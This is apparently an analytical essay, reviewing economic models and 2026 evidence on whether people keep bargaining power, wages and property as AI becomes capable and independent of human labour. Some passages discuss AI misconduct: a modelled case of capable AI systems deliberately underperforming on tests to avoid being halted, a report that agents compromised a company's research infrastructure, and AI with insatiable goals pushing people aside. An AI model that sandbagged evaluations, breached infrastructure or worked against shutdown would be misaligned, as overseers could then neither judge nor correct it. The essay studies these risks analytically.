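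People could also rely on their ability to do damage. Fully independent AI systems would leave people above the baseline only if people could destroy a larger fraction of AI output than the share they need. If productivity rose tenfold, they would need to be able to destroy more than a tenth. Losing 1 unit takes away a fifth of output when output is 5, but only a five-hundredth when it is 500, so the threat weakens unless the damage people can do grows as fast as AI output. Relying on this threat is also dangerous, because AI systems that gain nothing from people and fear sabotage would be better off without them.

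### Who collects the payment

I have assumed so far that people bargain with AI systems as one party. In practice, AI systems might need a few thousand technicians from a population of millions, and they could often choose which ones to hire.

Suppose an AI company needs one town's workforce to maintain its data centres, and two towns could do the job equally well. The work is worth 100 to the company. Without a contract, each town would get 10, which is less than it had before AI. If one town asks for 40, the other can ask for 39. They keep undercutting each other until one accepts 10, so neither town gains anything from the company's need for workers.

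Mohseni proves this for any number of identical groups above one. Whoever controls a chokepoint, an input the AI cannot get elsewhere, therefore has the leverage. The two towns could create a chokepoint by negotiating as a union, provided no third town would undercut them.

Chips are the most obvious chokepoint today. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the computing that AI depends on. This group stays above the baseline until independence passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. For the rest of the population to stay above the baseline, alignment must be at least 0.81 when independence is 0.5, and at least 0.96 when independence is 0.9.

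The size of this gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from a breakdown. When he sets both to the elite's levels, the majority needs no alignment at an independence of 0.5. There is good reason to expect the majority to bargain badly, since AI systems can replace one of its members with another. But an elected government that controlled the chips could bargain for everyone, and then much would depend on how well voters controlled the government.

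### How much care people need once AI does not need them

If AI systems are fully independent and people cannot threaten them, only alignment can keep people above the baseline. To provide for people at that level, the AI systems have to give up the share x_h that people need, and with it κ × x_h of output towards their own goal. In return people get a payoff of 0.63, which the AI values in proportion to its alignment, α. The AI gains from the gift only if

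α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × κ × x_h.

Equivalently, α must exceed κx_h ÷ (κx_h + 0.63). This minimum applies however bargaining power is divided between the two sides, but α must be somewhat higher if the AI has all of it.

| AI capability | Productivity in human hands | Share people need | Least alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if AI has all the bargaining power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
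| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

In the first three rows, AI gets better at using resources while people's needs stay the same. A plot of land that was once slightly useful for the AI's goal is now a hundred times as useful, so leaving it to people takes a hundred times as much devotion. In the last row, people's needs have shrunk as fast as the AI's uses have grown, so the devotion required is the same as at the start.

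The trend in α matters, but the individual numbers mean little because they depend on the units in which Mohseni measures the two payoffs. The trend depends on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to people at the baseline.

Some goals would not behave like this. An AI that keeps a city's water clean eventually has enough pumps, but one that tries to prove as many theorems as possible can always use another chip, and may prove more with each chip as it improves. According to well-known arguments, more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. Mohseni does not claim to have settled whether future AI systems will have open-ended goals, or whether the value of resources to them will outpace people's shrinking needs.

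He tested the effect of this premise by running his model with 16,384 combinations of parameters. About 42 per cent of the combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, and none did when it did not grow. These percentages reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. Exchange alone failed in 63 per cent of the combinations in both cases, so modest goals reduce how much care people need but do not make it unnecessary.

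AI systems might also learn to care about something measurable, such as satisfaction ratings, instead of people's welfare. If the rating reflects welfare only half as strongly as it should, a nominal alignment of 0.9 has the same effect as an alignment of about 0.82.

People who also want the power to correct AI do not need it to be more aligned as it becomes more capable. If they value correction as much as consumption, and each unit of control leads to a correction half the time, an alignment of 0.5 is enough to secure that power.

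### Why the handover is hard to manage

While people still have leverage, they could let AI become independent only if it promised to treat them well afterwards. But the AI would have to keep that promise after people had lost the means to enforce it. Political scientists know this problem from wars that start because a rising power cannot credibly promise restraint.

In Mohseni's two-stage version, people can stop the handover after the first stage and keep the terms they have, and they do so if they expect worse terms later. Often the more capable AI could have given both sides more than they have now if it had been able to commit to terms in advance.

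More alignment can make people more likely to stop the handover wastefully. In his example, they do so in 65 per cent of the possible later situations if the AI has no alignment, but in 86 per cent if alignment is 0.8, because the partly aligned AI treats them so well in the first stage that they have more to lose. Wasteful stops decline only when alignment is close to its maximum, falling to 43 per cent of situations at 0.99 and to none from 0.998 upwards.

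People also have to know when to stop, but if they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to perform badly on tests. Suppose it values continued operation at 100 and evaluators have a 30 per cent chance of catching it. Hiding its ability is then worthwhile if the drawbacks of doing so come to less than 70 on the same scale. This applies to well-meaning AI systems too, since being halted would also prevent them from pursuing their aims. Mohseni shows that, if highly capable systems are not too common, all of them will hide their abilities, and evaluators will be unable to infer anything about their intentions from a poor test score.

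That conclusion assumes that AI systems plan around their own evaluation. Researchers have already made language models underperform on purpose in capability tests, but Mohseni's result concerns systems that would choose to underperform on their own.

### Objections

*AI may remain a tool.* The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom Mohseni cites, expects AI systems to stay subservient because people will set their goals. Mohseni answers that the AI's owners would then be the ones bargaining with everyone else. This reply does not depend on whether AI stays subservient. If the owners can produce everything without other people, they have no more reason to pay those people than an independent AI would.

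Owners would not necessarily care so little about other people. They have relatives, friends and reputations, and many live in countries that can tax them. An owner who wants a comfortable life can be satisfied, although one who wants to beat a rival owner might not be. The reply establishes that people outside the ownership class would depend on the owners' goodwill or on the state, but not how badly they would do.

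*AI may leave people alone.* As people become weaker, pushing them aside gets easier, but there is also less to gain from it. An AI that can get everything it wants from deserts and asteroids has no need to take anyone's farmland. Mohseni accepts that people would then lose only the benefits of working with AI.

He answers that AI systems with insatiable goals would want the farm as well. Noah Smith, who is otherwise hopeful about human work, grants a similar possibility. If energy can be turned into computing, starving people to run more AI could be profitable. But the answer depends on the assumption that AI systems would have insatiable goals.

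*Growth may make people easier to support.* In an economy a thousand times larger, a good life for everyone might take only a thousandth of the resources. Mohseni agrees, but points out that needing so small a share does not by itself give anyone a reason to provide it. If AI systems don't care about people at all and need nothing from them, giving up even a thousandth is a loss for those systems. This part of the reply follows directly from the model.

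Growth is a much better answer if AI systems care a little about people. The last row of the table above shows that the degree of alignment people need can stay moderate however capable AI becomes, provided that human needs shrink fast enough. Mohseni doubts that they will, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. He is right that there is a minimum, since a human body needs roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day in any economy, but that minimum is low compared with what an advanced economy could produce. AI systems might still be unwilling to give people even that much if their goals are insatiable.

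*Very unequal partners sometimes stay together for good.* Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside larger cells more than a billion years ago. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last because the stronger side still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. Most horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

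The horses are a warning about relying on usefulness, but they owned no property and could not vote. We can't tell from their case whether property and politics would protect people who had become equally unnecessary.

### How much AI depends on people in 2026

AI systems' independence from people is hard to measure directly, because nobody has withdrawn all human help from a population of AI systems to see what it still produces. The nearest evidence comes from AI research, where AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI. AI companies themselves supply most of this evidence.

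OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Running time is a poor measure of contribution, though, since an agent can spend hours on something a researcher throws away.

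OpenAI's figures on supervision are more useful. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and agents spent very little of their effort on high-level planning. OpenAI reported these figures itself and used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded.

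Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI R&D work that its model Claude leads. It claims this share is about a quarter (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This figure is also self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude worked under human supervision even when it led.

The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October. According to Infobae's news report on the findings, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed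 about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with wide uncertainty.

METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant rather than a replacement, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his summary that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

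The developers' figures mostly show what AI adds while people are there, but dependence in the model concerns what AI could do after they left. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI accounts for about 40 per cent of the present pace. That 40 per cent would not necessarily continue if the researchers went home, just as a calculator that doubles an accountant's output produces nothing without the accountant.

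In late 2026, AI companies' statements suggested that their systems were moving towards greater independence from people, but did not claim that they had reached it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in its safety policy concerning AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR was less sure than Anthropic that earlier models fell short. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk.

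Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. The post is otherwise scathing about his motives. Anthropic has an interest in seeming advanced and responsible, so its forecasts deserve some caution. METR's finding that people still make the most important contributions is harder to dismiss, because it comes from outsiders who saw the internal data.

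People can also still stop the work. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. But when it restricted its Astra models further in August, the computing power allocated to them for this type of training fell by 59 per cent in a week, and other models took up about 85 per cent of what was freed, so the restrictions did little to reduce the computing power going to AI as a whole. The power to decide also lay with the company rather than the public.

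AI depends on people much more heavily outside the laboratory. In July 2023 the chip maker TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. More than 100,000 people install and repair power lines in the United States. According to the International Federation of Robotics, manufacturers worldwide had 162 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers in 2023. Even South Korea, the most automated country, had only about 1,000.

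The answer also depends on the time span. If everyone stopped work tomorrow, many power stations would fail within days or weeks, so AI systems would probably have almost no independence from people over the following month. If only the chip factories stopped, existing chips would go on running for years. Chip makers' leverage therefore acts much more slowly than power workers', and AI systems with enough chips could use that delay to find a substitute for the chip makers.

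Even if AI systems have little independence from people today, it could rise without a long warning. Suppose that keeping AI running takes a hundred kinds of task and that a failure in any one of them stops everything. Independence is still zero after machines have learned ninety-nine of the tasks, and it jumps to one when they learn the last. If work on some tasks can make up for gaps in others, the rise will be more gradual. Until machines learn the last task, the people who do it can stop the whole system, but they may be a small group of specialists whose employer or government does the bargaining. If a data centre and its power supply ran for a year, repairs included, without anyone going inside, that would be a better warning than any count of automated tasks.

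## Will human work pay enough to live on?

Even AI systems that could manage without people might hire them, because of comparative advantage. There may therefore always be some work for people, but comparative advantage does not determine what that work would pay.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose a unit of computing, including chips, power and any robots, can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or cook 2 meals. The machine is better at both, but each meal it cooks means 5 fewer reports, while each meal the person cooks means only half a report fewer. Output is therefore highest if the person cooks.

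The person takes an hour to cook 2 meals, which the machine could cook in 6 minutes. Nobody will pay more for the hour than those 6 minutes would cost, so the person cannot earn more than a tenth of the machine's rent. If living costs $10 a day, the wage is too low to live on whenever the machine rents for less than $100 over the same working day.

If the machine rents for $40 over eight hours, a person who cooks all day makes 16 meals and can earn up to $4, compared with 40 cents for writing reports. An employer who pays the cook $3.90 saves 10 cents compared with renting the machine to make the same meals. Both sides gain from the trade, but the cook still can't afford a room, groceries and heating.

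Overhead can also easily wipe out the employer's gain. If training the cook, checking for mistakes and providing kitchen space cost as much as 6 minutes of machine time per hour, the cook would not be worth hiring at any wage. Seven-year-olds presumably have a comparative advantage at something, but offices do not hire them for similar reasons.

The ceiling on a person's wage depends on the job at which they come closest to matching the machine. If the cook could give massages half as fast as the machine, and enough customers wanted them, the ceiling would be half the machine's rent instead of a tenth. The ceiling also depends on the rent. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise, but a company with spare chips can start another copy of an AI within minutes. If companies can build and run more machines for $20 a day each, competition will push the rent towards $20 and the cook's wage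 towards $2 or less.

### The case that scarce computing keeps people well paid

Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that pay for human work could stay high. In his example, a fixed amount of computing produces $1,000 of value as a doctor in an hour's appointment, and a human doctor produces $200. The same computing would produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so its owner would lose $1,000 by using it for medicine, and the human sees the patient instead. If patients became richer and would pay more for a doctor, the human could earn up to $400 an hour before AI took over the appointments, because the computing, which produces five times as much as the human, would then be worth $2,000 in medicine too.

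Smith expects customers to become much richer. If income per head reached $10 million, he writes, rich people would happily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. He accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but thinks most people might still have good jobs, many similar to those of 2024.

Critics reply that computing will become too cheap for this to work. Smith answers that more AI means more wealth, which raises the demand for AI and so the value of its best use, without limit. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the rent on computing depends on what the last unit adds, not on what all the units produce together. Water is worth more to humanity than diamonds, but a litre costs very little because there is so much water. If chip makers build enough machines to do all the engineering worth $2,000, the next machine will see patients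 for $1,000, and the ceiling on the human doctor's pay will drop to $200. It will drop further as more machines are built.

Smith claims only that good jobs for most people are possible, and perhaps likely, if some limit applies to AI but not to people. Computing power is such a limit, but people also need energy and land, so his argument does not cover the case where AI owners outbid people for them. As precedents, he cites farms that take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving households short, and cash crops that may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. When he republished the essay two years later, he presented it as a case for laws that keep data centres from taking too much land and energy.

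He doubts that energy will be the bottleneck, because chips are so hard to make. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But the cost of a factory is a poor guide to the cost of a computation. Factories have become far more expensive over the past half-century, yet a dollar now buys far more computing, because each new generation of factory makes chips with many more transistors.

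### Wages as machines learn more tasks

Comparative advantage takes the number of machines and their abilities as given, while growth models let both increase. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats all work as a collection of small tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs for each. Machines can do the tasks below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can. In an automated task, one unit of capital (chips, robots, factories) does as much as one worker. Output also depends on getting enough of every task done, just as a restaurant with a hundred cooks and one waiter serves few dinners.

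As in Hanson's earlier model, automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable but leaves people fewer of them. Workers earn more than capital does as long as

capital ÷ labour > automated share of tasks ÷ human-only share of tasks.

With 10 units of capital per worker, this holds until machines can do about 91 per cent (ten-elevenths) of the tasks. After that, some people do the same tasks as machines, and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

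Korinek and Suh's formula gives the following wages, relative to a wage of 1 with no automation. The calculation assumes that tasks are hard, but not impossible, to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5).

| Tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 units of capital per worker | Labour's share of income | Wage with 100 units of capital per worker | Labour's share of income |
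| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.3 | 91% | 3.9 | 99% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 65% | 10.0 | 95% |
| 80% | 3.7 | 38% | 18.6 | 86% |
| 90% | 1.2 | 11% | 30.5 | 55% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 9% | 1.0 | 1% |

Extra capital raises wages greatly while some tasks still require people. At 90 per cent automation, it raises the wage from 1.2 to 30.5. At full automation it has no effect on the wage, because machines can do everything workers do. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the model without the mathematics, describes a race between automation and capital accumulation, in which wages can fall even if machines can never do every task.

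Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for automation. If machines take over about 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise at roughly the same rate. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If that takes only 5 years, the collapse comes after about 3. In the last scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse at first but start to recover around the ninth year, once investors have built enough capital to make workers scarce again.

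After wages collapse in the 20-year version, the economy grows by 18 per cent a year while wages stay flat, at about 36 per cent of their initial level with the paper's starting values. The exact figures depend on parameters chosen for illustration, but the stagnation doesn't, because in the basic model a worker at full automation earns the same as one unit of capital, however much capital there is.

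Two extensions of the model push wages in opposite directions. If the owners of land, minerals and other resources in fixed supply receive a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years, even under the slow, steady automation that would otherwise keep raising them. If machines also do research, everything becomes more productive, including human labour, and wages rise again. Korinek and Suh expect both effects but do not model them together. Wages could also become very unequal. If workers differ in the hardest task they can do, a shrinking minority earns more and more while everyone else's pay falls to what a machine costs for the same work.

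### A ceiling set by the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the amount of computing will grow without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Growing food, producing energy and doing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, design and the arts may be supplementary.

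Machines eventually take over all the bottlenecks, though people may go on working beside them. A worker is then worth the computing that he or she saves:

highest possible wage = price of computing × computing needed to do the person's work.

People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but it pays less than this ceiling. If it paid more, companies would automate it.

The ceiling on wages could start quite high. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ and rented for around $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. If replacing a worker took as much computation as a brain performs, it would have cost between $20 and $3,000 an hour. But AI may need much less computation than a brain, and a tenfold fall in the price of computing would cut the lower figure to $2. In Restrepo's model the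 price stops falling at some level above zero, but nothing guarantees that wages would then cover food and rent.

In the model, labour's share of income falls towards zero because computing keeps growing while the number of people does not. Wages need not fall as a result. If an economy's output rises from 100 to 10,000 and its total wages rise from 60 to 90, workers earn 50 per cent more, even though their share of income drops from 60 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

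Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The proof covers total wages, so some workers could still lose while others gained. It also assumes that human skill and computing are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would need farmland, metals and electricity, and AI companies would be bidding for the same things. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails when such resources are scarce, but he expects the damage to be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

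This result and the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model can both hold because they start from different economies. In Restrepo's proof, the economy before AI has no computing at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker with no capital to work with earns exactly the wage that workers fall to after the collapse. People today earn much more than that because they work with plentiful machines that cost little to use. Once the same capital can produce just as much without workers, its owners can charge more for it, and workers lose that advantage.

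Scientific progress could keep wages up even as labour's share of income vanishes. In Restrepo's model, when AI does research, better technology multiplies the output of both people and machines. For example, if computing grew by 30 per cent a year and technology by 10, output would grow by 40 per cent and wages by 10. People could then live well on their wages, provided that rents and energy bills did not rise faster. Wages look fairly safe as long as the economy needs some task that only people can perform. Once no such task remains, whether people can live on their wages depends on whether technology raises the ceiling on wages faster than competition for land and energy raises the cost of living.

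### Work that might stay human

The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines were better at every useful task. He finds three limits on automation. General equilibrium limits come from comparative advantage, which might keep almost everybody employed. He points out, however, that the wage may not be enough to live on. Preference limits exist where customers want a person to do the work, and moral limits exist where people believe a person should do it.

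*Customers may want a person.* Computers have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, yet chess is more popular than ever because spectators want to see what people can do. Other customers pay for a handmade table, or want someone at a deathbed who can feel sorrow as well as recognise it. Only a small number of players can live on their winnings from competitive games, but care could employ many more people. About 4 million Americans already work as home health and personal care aides, though their typical pay was only about $17 an hour in 2024.

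The money for these jobs has to come from somewhere. Suppose the owners of AI companies in a city spend $10 billion a year, and everybody, owners and workers alike, spends a tenth of their income on human work. Total wages W then satisfy

W = 0.1 × ($10 billion + W),

which gives $1.1 billion, or about $2,200 a year for each of 500,000 workers. If everyone spent half of their income on human work, each worker would earn $20,000. If nobody in the city had any income except wages, wages would shrink to nothing, since some of the money would go to machines each time people spent it. Demand for human work can therefore spread income that people get from property or the state, but it can't replace it.

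People may also come to care less about whether a human does the work. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, is always available and never tires. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman doctor because it lacked the human touch, and most would not. Susskind agrees that few people would insist on a human however much better the machine was, and adds that people might come to prefer art made by machines. The preference for humans is likely to last longest where people value the particular person involved, as in sport or friendship, and to be weakest where the customer wants a result.

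*Morality or law may require a person.* Many people think that a human should pass sentence on a criminal or decide to fire a weapon. This alone employs few workers, since the United States has fewer than 50,000 judges and hearing officers. But Korinek and Suh show that wages can keep growing for everyone if society reserves enough jobs for people even though machines could do them. They call these nostalgic jobs. By their formula, with 100 units of capital per worker, reserving a tenth of all tasks would hold wages at about 30 times the level without machines.

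That result holds only if the economy cannot function without the reserved tasks. Restrepo lists judicial work as possibly supplementary. If it is, companies could use AI arbitrators to settle their disputes, and the courts could shrink. Reserved jobs would then pay well only if governments chose to fund them well.

Liability could reserve more work for people than moral conviction does. The main example in Garicano (2025), *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, is radiology. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists, and within a year a model could beat radiologists on some benchmarks. Demand for radiologists and their wages have since reached record highs, because real cases vary and someone has to be responsible for each one. Garicano shows that if every job needed a person in this way and computing were practically free, all income would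 go to workers. Pay would also become more equal, since expertise adds less when everyone has an excellent AI assistant.

The number of jobs depends on how long a person spends on each case. A radiologist who spends ten minutes on each scan can read about 50 in a long day. If the law requires only thirty seconds of attention and a signature, they could approve 1,000. Employment would fall unless patients had twenty times as many scans. A legislature could also allow insurers to cover AI errors directly, which would remove the need for the signature.

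*There may always be more problems to solve.* Garicano argues that computing will stay scarce if the stock of problems grows with it. Somebody has to turn a messy need into a task that AI can attempt, by specifying it, supplying data and checking the result. If a solved task is worth $100 on average and preparing it costs $60, businesses will keep creating tasks until they have used all the spare computing, which then rents for $40 per task. If preparation costs $100 or more, they stop, some computing stands idle and the rent for computing falls to zero.

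He concludes that people become redundant only if AI can work without them, there is more computing power than the available problems can use, and new problems cost too much to prepare. This is a reasonable test of whether human work would be worth anything, but it is less useful for judging whether people could live on their wages, since a positive rent for computing supports a positive wage but not necessarily a decent one.

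Until machines can do everything, pay also depends on which abilities AI gains first. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) studies people and machines that are each better at one side of a problem. Suppose an AI is better at law than a human lawyer, but she is better at understanding clients, and she is paid to help when the AI is stuck. If the AI improves at law, she wastes less time on legal problems she can't solve, and her income rises. If it improves at understanding clients, it stops needing her help with the questions she was good at. Her income then falls if she and the AI can combine partial answers, but it may rise if they can only exchange complete solutions. Ide and Talamàs note that existing studies of human–AI teams do not show which case is more common.

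### What happened to the horses

The first engines increased the demand for horses. Railways replaced horses on long journeys but brought more goods to the stations, and horses hauled them from there. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, the number of working horses in England did not peak until 1901, at 3.25 million. By 1924, after the arrival of cars, lorries and tractors, there were fewer than 2 million. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million in 1960. Since 1890, the horse population has fallen by about 40 per cent worldwide and about 90 per cent in Europe.

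Horses always had a comparative advantage in something. Clark observes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but that wage would not have paid for the horse's feed. Smith puts more weight on other costs, because feed became cheaper. Stables took up city land and horses needed people to look after them, and both the land and the people's time had become worth more elsewhere.

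The horse analogy is a good argument against the claim that comparative advantage guarantees a living, but a less reliable prediction of what will happen to people. Unlike a horse, a ploughman could learn to drive a tractor, and people have moved into new occupations many times since. This ability matters for wages as long as people can learn the new work before AI does. People also have property and votes, which horses lacked. These could keep people alive and comfortable after their work had lost its value, but would not restore that value.

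### Jobs in 2025 and 2026

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed the payroll company ADP's records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. This gap had widened steadily since the first version of the study in August 2025. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

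The 19 per cent gap compares these young workers' employment in more exposed occupations with that in less exposed ones, so it is not the share who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, for example, a gap of this size would put the exposed ones at 89. Much of the gap could also come from companies hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing anyone.

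Other research supports both findings. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, several researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the wider economy and found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast since the release of ChatGPT. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than a couple of per cent.

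The cause of the gap among young workers is still disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that critics challenged the Stanford finding as soon as it appeared, although the study had tried to control for other economic shocks. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so AI can hardly explain a decline that began earlier that year, when central banks were raising interest rates quickly. Interest rates are a weaker explanation for a gap that was still widening in 2026. According to Brookings, several of the best-known studies combine employment records with measures of each occupation's exposure to AI or use of it. However, employers have not always handed over the tasks that AI could do.

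These studies are good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026, and decent evidence that AI had made it harder to start a career in some occupations. They are poor evidence about full automation, because they describe an economy in which people still do tasks that machines cannot. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for most of the transition to full automation and fall steeply near the end, so wages could stay healthy for decades whether or not they later collapsed.

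Labour's share of income would give an earlier warning. In the table above, with 10 units of capital per worker, it falls from 91 to 65 per cent as automation goes from 50 to 70 per cent, while the wage is still rising. A fall could have other causes, since the American labour share had been falling for two decades before ChatGPT. It would be stronger evidence of AI's effect if the share fell fastest in the industries that used the most AI, and if companies there stopped paying more for experienced workers as computing became cheaper to rent.

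## Will people who own things keep them?

If machines did all the repairs in a city, a plumber's van and tools would earn him nothing, but shares in the company that ran the machines could pay for his food and rent. That would work only if the law kept treating the shares as his and the income still covered what he needed.

### Living like retirees

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argues that people should judge a future full of far more capable machines as they would judge a foreign country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she looks for low prices, people she likes and safety from theft. She need not share the locals' values, as long as they obey a law that protects her property. Hanson thinks that if the machines use the same law to keep the peace with people as they use among themselves, people could live on their "retirement income" for a long time.

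The argument that people will keep what they own depends on the same property law covering both people and AI systems. AI systems that trade with one another need rules against theft to protect their own interests, so people would only have to remain covered by those rules, not persuade the systems to adopt them.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes an economy of copied human minds that doubles in less than a month, while ordinary humans live comfortably on its margins. At one doubling a month, savings that kept pace would turn $1,000 into about $4 million in a year, so a tiny stake would be enough to live on. But somebody who left their money idle for six months would fall behind the economy by a factor of 64. The law would also have to be very durable, because some of these minds would run up to a thousand times faster than people. A thirty-year human retirement would seem to them like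 thirty thousand years, much longer than any human legal system has lasted.

People who own nothing get nothing from this arrangement. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argued that total wealth should rise as wages fell, so everyone could do better, but only if the wealth were shared. According to the World Inequality Report, the poorer half of humanity owns about 2 per cent of the world's wealth, or very roughly $2,500 each. If an owner spent 5 per cent of this each year and it still grew by 15 per cent a year, they would have $125 to spend in the first year and would wait about 24 years for an income of $10 a day. Someone with no wage would spend the whole sum on living costs within a year.

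Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, is more optimistic in *Life after work*. It points out that people also live on investments, rents and government transfers, and expects people to be far wealthier than today even if wages are low. People with no investments or property would have only the transfers.

Capital might also bring more power than it does now. Today it is hard to buy talent with money, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to be hired. The US War Department gave Samuel Langley $50,000 for his flying machine, which fell into the Potomac River in December 1903. Nine days later the Wright brothers, who made bicycles, flew theirs. Once AI can do engineering, a rich investor can rent a thousand copies of the best AI engineer, and a poor inventor will have no rare skill to compete with. This is the main reason to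 think that capital will matter more after AGI, and that early differences in wealth could become permanent.

Some capital may still do badly. If everyone can rent the same AI engineer, the advantage passes to whoever owns what remains scarce. A share in a power station might rise sharply while an office block, or a pension fixed in dollars, lost most of its value.

### A smaller share of a larger total

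Suppose people start with 90 per cent of all wealth and AI systems with 10 per cent. Every investment earns 20 per cent a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, while people spend a quarter of their return, so their wealth grows by 15 per cent a year.

| Year | People's share of wealth | People's wealth, compared with the start | All wealth, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
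| 25 | 76% | 33 | 39 |
| 50 | 52% | 1,084 | 1,885 |
| 100 | 11% | 1.2 million | 9.3 million |

After a century, people own a ninth of everything, down from nearly all of it, even though nobody has stolen from them. They are also more than a million times richer.

In this example, people could avoid most of the decline by keeping their spending at the first year's level instead of raising it as they grew richer. Their share would then never fall below 87 per cent. But saving more would not close the gap if people's investments earned less than AI systems' investments.

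In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Millidge gives several reasons to expect lower returns. He compares people to the landed aristocrats who owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began. The fastest growth came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, often owned by founders who had started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. An index fund would not have solved the problem, because it holds established companies and misses most start-ups. A company founded by AI systems might likewise grow from its own profits and never sell a share to a human.

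Existing owners would have to capture all the new value to keep their share. If 1 per cent goes to newcomers each time the economy renews its capital, the original owners hold 37 per cent after a hundred rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half. If they captured exactly half, they would hold about a thousandth after ten rounds. He thinks almost everyone might live in great abundance while humanity's share of the economy shrinks towards zero, and he worries mainly about who controls the future.

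### Land and energy

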